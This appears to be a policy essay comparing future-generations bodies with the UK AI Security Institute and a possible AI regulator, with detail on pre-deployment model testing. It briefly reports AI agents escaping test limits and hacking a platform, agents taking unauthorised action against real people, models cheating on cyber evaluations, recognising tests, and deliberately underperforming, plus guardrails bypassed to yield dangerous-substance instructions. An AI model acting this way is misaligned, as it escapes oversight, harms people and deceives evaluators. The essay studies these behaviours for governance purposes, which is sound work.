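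This reply appears to conflict with the argument from ignorance, which calls for a broad mandate. The conflict disappears if the mandate limits which interests the guardian protects but not which dangers it protects them from. The guardian's job could be to defend survival, basic needs and working institutions against any threat, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Its mandate would cover AI whenever AI threatened one of those things, but would exclude most of what governments do.

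Accountability to living people can give a guardian body some of the legitimacy it still lacks. FDSD, a British charity that works on democracy and sustainable development, suggests that an office for future generations gains legitimacy when citizens take part in its work and governance. González-Ricoy adds that existing arrangements need justifying too, since they also impose decisions on people who never agreed to them.

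Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, supports the defenders by arguing that a claim to represent somebody can be democratically legitimate without that person's authorisation. But he doubts that the living govern later people at all, because imposing a burden on people is different from having authority over them. If he is right, the democratic argument for proxies is much weaker, and defenders must rely mostly on the argument from justice. Zwarthoed points out that the argument from justice supports a representative only if the representative actually makes things fairer, at a reasonable cost. Checking this requires looking at results, and Wales has the longest recent record.

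### What the Welsh commissioner has changed

The most famous case is a relief motorway that the Welsh Government planned to build south of Newport, across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels, to take traffic off the M4. It would have cost about £1.4 billion. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, argued that the plan did not fit the 2015 act. A planning inspector recommended approval after a long public inquiry, but Mark Drakeford, the first minister, cancelled the road in June 2019.

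Admirers of the act often count the road's cancellation as its great victory. Drakeford first cited the cost, but said he would have rejected the road even if the money had been available, because he gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector did. Politics may also explain the decision, since Drakeford had recently replaced a first minister who favoured the road, and their party was divided over it. Howe, the commissioner, could have influenced his environmental judgement, but conservation groups had been making the same case for years. She probably made the cancellation easier to defend, though it is much harder to establish whether she caused it.

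In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), the Welsh parliament, the government called the commissioner a leading contributor to a 2023 duty on socially responsible public procurement. It also said that the commissioner's 2022 review of the government led directly to a plan for improving how officials apply the act. Ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the office, so they were partly assessing their own work. According to Hutt (2025), the minister responsible, by May 2024 officials had completed 18 of the plan's actions and made another 15 part of their everyday processes, with 17 still in progress. The actions were mostly things like training, guidance and a new forum for long-term thinking.

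The commissioner's 2025 report is a better test, because it made 50 specific recommendations, 46 of them for the Welsh Government. Hutt initially replied in July 2025, welcoming the report and describing work already under way, but left considering each recommendation in detail until the autumn. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) that all but four or five public bodies had responded by February 2026.

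One recommendation asked every public body to plan for accreditation as a payer of the real living wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. About 90% accepted it, at least in principle, but accepting only commits a body to having a plan by 2027. The number of accredited bodies had risen from 13 to 17 out of 56. The first minister had also written to all public bodies in December 2024 to encourage the same thing, so the increase can't be attributed to the commissioner alone.

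The living wage is an odd priority for a guardian of future generations. Walker justifies it by the long-term effects of poverty, which is reasonable, but the people who get the money are alive and can vote. A sceptic could see this as a mild case of what Karnein fears, in which people invoke future generations to give a good cause more authority. A mandate confined to basic conditions of life would have made the choice harder to justify.

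Prevention is much closer to the purpose of the office. Presentism discourages policies such as spending now to stop people falling ill in 30 years, and the act lists prevention among the ways public bodies must work. Walker told the committee that a decade of advocacy had not achieved as much as his office wanted. Some years earlier, the office and the government had agreed on a method for calculating the share of a budget spent on prevention, but nobody used it. Walker had started applying it with finance directors, and one council was considering targets, but the work had not yet affected a budget.

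Walker said the government's budget process was perhaps the greatest frustration for both him and Howe. Ministers have refused to ring-fence money for prevention, so managers can spend it on more urgent needs. The health service has cut preventive funding as demand for acute care has grown, which Walker's report called "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

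The Auditor General for Wales reached a similar verdict in a separate 2025 report, finding that the act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had set good examples, but others had given the act little or no explicit consideration, and the auditor singled out the health system. This verdict covers the whole act, and it would be unfair to blame the commissioner's office, which has about 30 staff, for all of the act's shortcomings. It is also unclear what Wales would have done without a commissioner.

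Still, public bodies have fairly clearly been more willing to adopt the commissioner's advice on strategies, training and procedures than advice that meant taking money from people who needed it that year. Advice on preventing an AI catastrophe would often be similarly hard to follow, because the costs come early and success is invisible. Even Welsh health boards, which have a legal duty to consider the long term and must answer the commissioner's recommendations, have mostly not moved the money.

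## The case for a regulator, or for linking the two

Welsh health boards at least have to answer the commissioner, whereas an AI company that gets a worrying test result from AISI can still release the model the next day. Some critics conclude that a body which can only test or advise protects nobody, and that protecting present and future people from AI requires a regulator with legal power over developers. Others would keep both existing kinds of body and link them to combine the institutes' knowledge with the commissioners' mandate for the future, since neither has both.

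The critics' view fits the ordinary meaning of "guardian", which implies the power to protect. Someone who could only write letters to the people endangering a child would be more like a concerned neighbour than a guardian.

### Ten gaps in British law

The fullest official case for legal powers comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Five weeks earlier its members had questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of four big developers, and finally AISI alongside senior officials, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

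1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statute gives the state access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what a developer claims about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on a company's own use of a model before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. Developers do not have to report incidents.
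7. The state lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to hold someone liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

AISI partly fills the gaps in access, verification and safety evidence, but only as far as developers allow. It cannot close the other gaps.

People born in 2120 would rank these gaps differently from someone harmed next week. Redress would be of little use to them, because a company that published a dangerous model in 2027 will probably no longer exist. Liability might still make a developer more careful, but mostly about harms that could reach a court while the company exists. Future generations would benefit more from a definition of acceptable risk, a power to halt a deployment and safeguards on irreversible releases.

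Testing a model before its public release does not protect against accidents during the company's own tests. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked what companies had to report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

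The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doubts that any single measure would be enough and suggests that five may have to work together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The convention matters because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

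The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation on which AISI has relied, which would be hard if the same body also had powers of compulsion. The committee's division of labour suggests a solution, with researchers informing decisions about which risks society should accept, but the decisions themselves "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI's scientists can estimate how much a model would help a would-be poisoner, but deciding how much help is too much is a political question, and voters can't remove the scientists. On this reasoning, ministers or a regulator that answers to Parliament should have the power to stop a release, and AISI should remain the adviser.

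### Testing without teeth

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, had asked for powers two years earlier. Its *Safety first?* (2024) appeared six months after AISI's launch, when three of the four major developers had reportedly failed to provide the early access AISI wanted. Developers that did cooperate usually let testers send prompts to a model but not inspect its training data. A company could also submit a model for testing, then change its safety features before selling it.

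The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing new drugs against standards set only by the drug company, with a regulator that could not refuse approval. It wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that looked too unsafe. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the institute suggested fees or a levy on the industry might be necessary.

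The Ada Lovelace Institute itself describes a weakness in the comparison with drugs. A drug regulator knows fairly well who will take a medicine and why, but a general-purpose model can end up in a school, a bank or a weapons laboratory, and tests of the model alone reveal little about the safety of products built on it. A regulator that approved models would therefore have weaker evidence than a clinical trial provides. It would approve some unsafe models and reject some safe ones, and its approval could reassure people more than it should. That seems a better argument for provisional approvals, which the regulator can withdraw, than for having no regulator.

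By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised AISI's technical capacity but considered AISI disconnected from regulatory action. Parliamentary support followed in September with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee's members wanted a new oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

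ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed turning AISI into the regulator. This would be quicker than building a second body, and the people with enforcement powers would understand the test results. But it would also most directly risk losing the companies' trust.

### Would powers cost the testers their access?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on a planned AI bill. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), they argued that AISI should have a statutory footing and operational freedom but no regulatory role, because becoming a regulator would undermine industry's trust in it. Their model was the National Data Guardian, which is legally independent of the health department and publishes guidance on data, while another body, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data law. They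 accepted that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be needed, but disagreed about how soon.

Companies might share less even with a separate AISI if they expected their admissions to reach a regulator. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie takes this worry seriously but thinks strict limits on what the two bodies can share would solve it. He points out that financial regulation faced the same problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators.

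Such limits have a drawback that Ritchie doesn't discuss. If AISI finds something alarming in a voluntary test and cannot tell the regulator, the regulator has the power to act but doesn't know about the problem. A workable rule would have to let AISI share some findings, such as evidence of an imminent danger to life, or let the regulator order a separate test and hire AISI to run it.

Ritchie also worries about relying on companies' goodwill. AISI now gives companies a useful free service, but a company that learns of a new danger from AISI and releases the model anyway could be sued for negligence. As models become more dangerous, cautious lawyers have more reason to advise companies against asking AISI to test them. Voluntary testing might therefore work for years but fail when it is most needed.

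Events in autumn 2026 weakened the argument from trust. AISI had no regulatory powers for companies to fear, yet *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let it test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If Washington was the main obstacle, the companies' trust in AISI did not determine its access. A British law requiring access might not have secured it either, because the two governments would have given the companies opposite orders.

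The British government nevertheless began seeking such powers that month. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Unless the American government agrees to help, Britain's power over a company in California would depend largely on how much business the company does in Britain.

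Some opponents reject a dedicated regulator. In a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth. The government also prefers to regulate most AI where people use it. Ritchie argues that only the developer can make a model hard to misuse, so asking the developer once is simpler than asking thousands of its customers, although a medical regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than an AI regulator would. The existing regulators were also short of money for this work. The Tony Blair Institute counted £10 million to build their AI abilities in 2024, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

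### What each body can compel

The first AI safety institutes were designed without regulatory powers, notes the law firm Burges Salmon in a comparison with the European Union's AI Office. The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the Office to demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

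| Body | Whom it can compel | What it can make them do | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Nobody | Nothing; developers cooperate by choice | None |
| CAISSI | Nobody | Nothing; developers cooperate by agreement | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Provide documents and access; reduce serious risks | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
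| Welsh commissioner | Public bodies in Wales | Publish a response to recommendations, and follow them unless they have a good reason not to or another way to the same goal | None |
| Finnish committee | Nobody outside Parliament | Nothing directly; it prepares Parliament's reply to the government | None |
| UN envoy | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| UK regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants | Developers | Give access for testing; meet conditions for release | Could set conditions and intervene after harm |

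Neither AI safety institutes nor future-generations bodies can make an AI company do anything. The Welsh commissioner has more formal power than AISI, but that power is over hospitals and councils.

CAISI's parent department, the US Department of Commerce, does have the power to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the stated reasons were national security and a disagreement over a security flaw. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The University of Surrey notes that users in allied countries had no warning, and that the controls ended on 1 July.

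So a government can stop a release within days if it has jurisdiction and a suitable law, even one written for another purpose. The episode is less encouraging as an example of guardianship, because Lutnick had no duty to consider later generations and Britain could neither resist the order nor issue one like it. Ritchie draws the same lesson from the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release and decided who could use it first, while the British government had no formal say.

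### Designs that link knowledge to a mandate

Proposals to combine expert bodies with representatives of future people predate AISI. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposed four additions to government. Research institutions inside the state would study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Lawmakers would have to write posterity impact assessments, much like the statements Thompson proposed. Futures assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would speak for future people, and eventually one house of the legislature would be devoted to them.

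An AI safety institute would fit easily into the research part of this scheme. Its scientists could brief an assembly of ordinary citizens on what a new class of model can do, and the citizens could say which risks they thought fair to impose on their descendants. But an assembly that met a few times a year could not keep up with individual releases. Its judgements would be more useful for general rules, such as when to let developers publish model weights.

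*Future Proof* (2021), written by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes a system closer to ordinary administration. It adapts the "three lines of defence" that banks use to manage risk. In a bank, traders manage their own risks, a separate risk department supervises them, and auditors check both. In government, eight new units would each be responsible for one risk. A chief risk officer, whose office would report to Parliament, would oversee them, and an independent extreme-risks institute would provide an outside check.

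Under that plan, an AI unit could use AISI's findings, and the chief risk officer could tell Parliament that ministers were ignoring them. The officer could also compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which a body that studies only AI cannot do. The plan has no spokesperson for future people as such, and assumes that the extreme risks matter most to them. It also applies only within government, so none of the three lines could compel a developer.

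Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, took the Welsh act as his model instead. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, first introduced in the House of Lords in 2019, would have created a commissioner for the whole United Kingdom and a joint committee of both houses of Parliament. Public bodies would have had to assess how their decisions affected future generations. No version of the bill became law.

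Some of the bill's critics were longtermists themselves. They thought its language was so vague and its goals so general that interest groups could capture the new system or steer it towards their existing aims. They also objected to the burden on public bodies. For example, an assessment that delays a reservoir by a year may well harm the people it is meant to protect.

A reader of the critique asked whether the same objections applied to a chief risk officer or an extreme-risks institute. The critics agreed that any institution can drift or be captured, but answered that extreme risks are easier to define, so outsiders can check the work. For example, paid forecasters could publish their own estimates, and "red teams" could look for mistakes. Progress towards general wellbeing is harder to check. This reply is fairly convincing for engineered germs and cyberattacks, but weaker for a slow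 loss of self-government, where forecasters would first have to agree on what to count.

### One release under four arrangements

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company in California finishes training a frontier model and plans to sell access worldwide in week 8 and publish the weights in week 20. Thorough testing would reveal that the model can guide an amateur through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The model's safeguards usually prevent this while the company runs it, but anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards in a day.

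With only an institute, which is roughly Britain's position in December 2026, AISI asks for the model in week 1 and the company decides whether to send it. If the company agrees, AISI finds the problem by about week 4 and tells the company and certain officials. The company then strengthens the safeguards and reports back. The Star quotes an AISI scientist as saying that companies "actually strengthen their system with us", so the version on sale in week 8 is probably safer than it would have been, but the better safeguards don't make the weights any safer.

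The public may hear none of this, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds some results that contain sensitive material. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told an MP that ministers give no running commentary on which models it tests, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In week 20, officials may know that the weights are dangerous but have no legal way to prevent their publication, though they can telephone the company or the White House. If the company refused the test in week 1, AISI starts learning about the model in week 8, at the same time as everybody else.

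Now suppose Britain has a commissioner with the Welsh powers and no institute. The commissioner learns about the model from the launch announcement. Nobody on the staff can test it for biological dangers, and the company can ignore the commissioner's questions. The commissioner still has twelve weeks before the weights are published to object that publication is irreversible. But that objection would rest on general principle, and the company could reply that the commissioner had no evidence against this particular model. If the health service plans to use the model, the commissioner can review that plan and make the health service respond.

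With a regulator advised by an institute, the law requires the company to submit the model and its safety evidence in week 1, before offering it in Britain. AISI tests the model and sends its findings to the regulator by week 5. In week 8 the regulator might allow the sale on condition that the company strengthens the safeguards and reports incidents, but forbid it to publish the weights. The company could challenge the decision in court, so the reasons would probably become public, apart from the dangerous details.

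The regulator can keep the company from selling the model in Britain, and can fine it if it has British revenue or assets, but it can't stop somebody in Manchester from downloading weights the company has published in California. A company with little British business might accept the ban and publish anyway. A regulator therefore has much more power over irreversible releases when the developer is based in its country, or when several countries act together.

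The regulator would also apply only the test the legislature had given it. Almost any sensible test would rule out a model that could help make a pathogen, but a test that counted only deaths and financial losses might allow a model that let a small group run a country's administration without the cooperation of its officials.

In the last arrangement, AISI still relies on consent but must report to a commissioner. By week 5 the commissioner has a confidential copy of the findings and asks questions AISI may not have considered, such as how long copies of the weights would remain usable and whether anyone could ever recall them. In week 7 the commissioner publicly recommends that ministers oppose publication, without revealing how to misuse the model. If the law gives ministers four weeks to reply, their answer is public by week 11, nine weeks before the weights are due to be published.

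Nobody in this arrangement can stop the release either, but ministers cannot later claim they didn't know. If the company refuses the test, AISI has to report the refusal, and the commissioner can publish it. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2024, similarly suggested that the government name developers that did not submit their models. A duty to report would be a real change for AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

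The drawback is that the company now has two audiences, one of which exists to speak out. The company might send the model later, with more restrictions, or not at all. The commissioner's staff would need security clearance and would have to avoid publicising every alarming result, since a few embarrassing leaks could end the voluntary testing.

A commissioner could be more useful long before week 1. Britain still has to decide which risks are acceptable, which is the first gap on the MPs' list. A legal duty to consult the commissioner when setting those limits would bring long-run interests into the regulator's test for every later model, without revealing any company's secrets to the commissioner. It would also give the commissioner months to think, rather than the few weeks a release allows.

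## Technical expertise and access to unreleased models

A limit on acceptable risk is of little use unless somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. In Britain, this is the job of AISI, whose staff can test models, often before release. A future-generations office has neither the staff nor the access. It might use outside expertise, as many public bodies do, but whether that would work depends on what testing a model involves.

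### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement. In May 2026 the American institute announced new agreements with three developers, described in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The agreements allow testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government can take part.

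According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), staff choose the tasks, write the scoring rules and draft the report before they get access to a model, because they may have very little time with it. This also makes it harder for testers to change their method after seeing a result they dislike.

The developer then provides the model. AISI asks for the version the developer plans to release and for a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Refusals hide a model's abilities without removing them, so someone who gets round the safeguards can still use them. AISI also asks to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a chosen subject, and to talk to the developer's own evaluators. It wants guarantees that the developer won't log its prompts, presumably because the developer could use them to train its next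 model to pass the tests.

AISI uses four kinds of test. Automated sets of questions and tasks cover many subjects quickly. Agent tasks give the model software tools and a job with many steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as chemistry probe the model themselves. Human studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search. Human studies give the most direct evidence of whether a model would help a criminal, but they take so long that AISI can't run them for every danger.

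In all of these, testers try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, changing settings and adding tools. They practise on different tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise the score would be too high.

Some tasks, such as finding a hidden password, are easy to score because the model either succeeds or fails. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so experts write a marking guide, a second AI model uses it to mark the answers, and AISI calibrates those marks against human experts' marks. Partial credit can show that a model is close to a dangerous ability it doesn't yet have. The testers then compare the scores with those of people or earlier models.

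AISI's plan in 2024 was to start with quick tests and move to slower ones only if the results were worrying:

| Level | What testers do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | First | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailored attacks and some expert red-teaming | If light tests find a relevant increase in ability | 1–2 weeks |
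| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human studies | If there is a large jump in ability or a worrying standard result | Several weeks |

Finally, AISI reports to the developer and suggests fixes. The developer can strengthen the safeguards and let the testers try again, or release the model as it is. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* includes a House of Lords exchange about Fable 5 and Mythos. A peer said that AISI had found ways round their guardrails before launch, that some of these could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

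AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a company that waited for a clean result would never release anything. Releasing a model with known weaknesses therefore isn't necessarily reckless, but it leaves the company to decide how much weakness is tolerable.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, the simpler of which is the capture-the-flag challenge, where a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI ran the harder challenges five times each on average and let the model use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

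A challenge like this tests one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment.

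Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, though some of that improvement could be luck. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which is harder to attribute to luck because no model had finished it before.

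The bigger weakness is that the simulated networks had no security staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI also measures progress across models by their "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months.

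A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4.7) in *m* months. In a year, it grows almost sixfold, compared with not quite threefold at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would reach about an hour and a half after a year.

The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

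Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly, even though it capped them at 2.5 million tokens per task, far fewer than in the network simulations. AISI doesn't know whether they represent a new, faster trend. It is building harder tests, but at this rate those may soon be too easy as well.

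### Whose findings reach the developers

According to NIST, the American institute CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. AISI reports a total of over 30 models, but one model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI hadn't necessarily done more.

The reports that developers publish on each major model, usually called system cards or model cards, are more informative. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI.

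CAISI doesn't seem to lack talent. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But AISI has more than three times as many staff. Some of CAISI's findings may also be classified, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, though at least one has come out since. So the system cards are good evidence that AISI finds things developers consider worth reporting, but weaker evidence that CAISI doesn't.

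The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies a wider range of subjects than its American counterpart. It published about 40 blog posts in the first ten months of 2026, on topics such as fraud, biological tools and whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the American institute towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The two institutes also work together, and in July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

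### Limits of testing

Companies decide whether to give outside testers access to a model, and how much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine the internals fully and fine-tune the model. Outside testers usually get only black-box access, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

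Companies have reason to be careful, because testers with deeper access could work out trade secrets about a model's design, and a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal who got hold of it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with precautions like those other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and vetted staff.

Evaluators also often have little time. Some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under AISI's 2024 plan, that is long enough for light tests but not for standard tests or the longer human studies. Better preparation may have made testing faster since then, but experts still need time to explore an unfamiliar model.

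A limit on tokens makes a model look weaker in evaluations than it is, while cheating can make it look stronger. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could let a deceptive model behave well until its release.

### What a future-generations office could do instead

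The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has about 30 staff, and the office's *Annual Report 2024-2025* gives a fair idea of their skills. That year they answered a record 540 requests for advice on subjects such as climate, procurement, food and corporate planning. They also ran 39 training sessions and events, and analysed 238 well-being objectives and the 2,155 steps that public bodies had planned towards them. This is skilled policy work, but it doesn't require anyone who could tell whether an AI model can break into a network. The commissioner's five missions are implementing the act, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. AI comes up in the plans for the following year, as principles for the office's own use of it.

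The Welsh commissioner's office regularly uses outside help. A statutory panel advises the commissioner, Cardiff Metropolitan University worked with the office on research into climate change and culture, and Audit Wales contributed to the office's 2025 report. In turn, Finland's Committee for the Future asked the office for written evidence on building long-term well-being into national budgets.

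If a future-generations office took the place of the AI Security Institute (AISI), it could test a model before release only if the developer agreed to let in specialists the office had hired. Those specialists could also test models that are already public, and they would have white-box access without needing permission if a company had published the weights. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open-weight models would help a government prepare, but it would come too late to stop anyone from downloading them.

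A cheaper option would be to read what developers already publish. Charnock and colleagues learned from a document Anthropic had published that AISI had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A policy adviser with no laboratory could have learned the same thing and asked ministers whether a week was enough.

### Can a generalist borrow expertise?

Parliamentary committees routinely rely on other people's expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has 11 members, and its main job is to examine a government department and its associated bodies. Before listing ten gaps in British law, it questioned insiders from AI companies and had help from Parliament's own researchers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing on the risks of AI and its governance, came out the day before the hearing in October. The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing,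 and it is a serious piece of work that no member had to test a model to write.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise heard about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. Committees are good at listening to the victims and witnesses of such harms, but there are none for a model's unused ability to help make a pathogen, so someone has to look for it. The business committee seems to have recognised this, since it argues in its report that the government can't manage AI safety without people who have the right skills.

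Bodies that borrow an institute's expertise also depend on its availability. In July, the Business and Trade Committee requested a meeting with AISI. When AISI eventually replied, it offered a date during a parliamentary recess, when the committee's members would be away. Such a delay is annoying in an inquiry lasting months, but a commissioner who had to comment on a model within a week would have missed the chance.

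A public auditor is a more encouraging comparison. The Auditor General for Wales can find that health boards are neglecting prevention without being a doctor. Auditors have a legal right to documents and explanations, and they can hire specialists where they lack expertise. International auditing standards require them to check that an outside expert is competent and objective, and the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion.

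Auditing public bodies works largely because they keep records that can be examined afterwards. There may be no record of what a new model can do until someone tests it. A generalist office is therefore better suited to auditing AISI's evaluations than to replacing them. It could check whether testers followed the plan they wrote beforehand, how many days the company gave them, and whether it fixed the weaknesses they reported. It would still need a specialist to judge, for example, whether 2.5 million tokens was a sensible limit. It would also need the legal right to see the evaluation, which the Welsh commissioner doesn't have.

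Even AISI relies on outside expertise. In its cyber tests, it had given AI agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took unauthorised action against real people in July 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the National Cyber Security Centre with helping it tighten internet controls and introduce live monitoring, which allowed it to resume most testing by October. But AISI's own security team had spotted the unusual data transfers that revealed the problem, and an office without technical staff might not have known that it needed help.

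An experiment could test how well an office can rely on borrowed expertise. In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) used an "auditing game" to compare ten ways of catching models that deliberately underperform, and a similar game could compare offices. Organisers would plant faults in some old evaluation reports, such as a token limit that was too low, practice tasks that reappeared in the scored test, or a conclusion the data didn't support. AISI staff and a generalist office with money for consultants would each get a week to find them. If the office found nearly as many as AISI staff, a future-generations body could check technical work without its own laboratory. If it missed most of them, its approval of an evaluation would be weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

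That experiment wouldn't show whether a generalist can decide what to test. The best evidence on that would be a list of dangers that such an office raised before AISI did and that later measurements confirmed. Access needs a separate trial, in which a commissioner asks a developer to admit hired testers before a release. Apollo Research's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that testers don't have to work for a government to get access, but Anthropic might be less willing to admit testers working for an office whose job is to object in public.

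## Independence from ministers and security agencies

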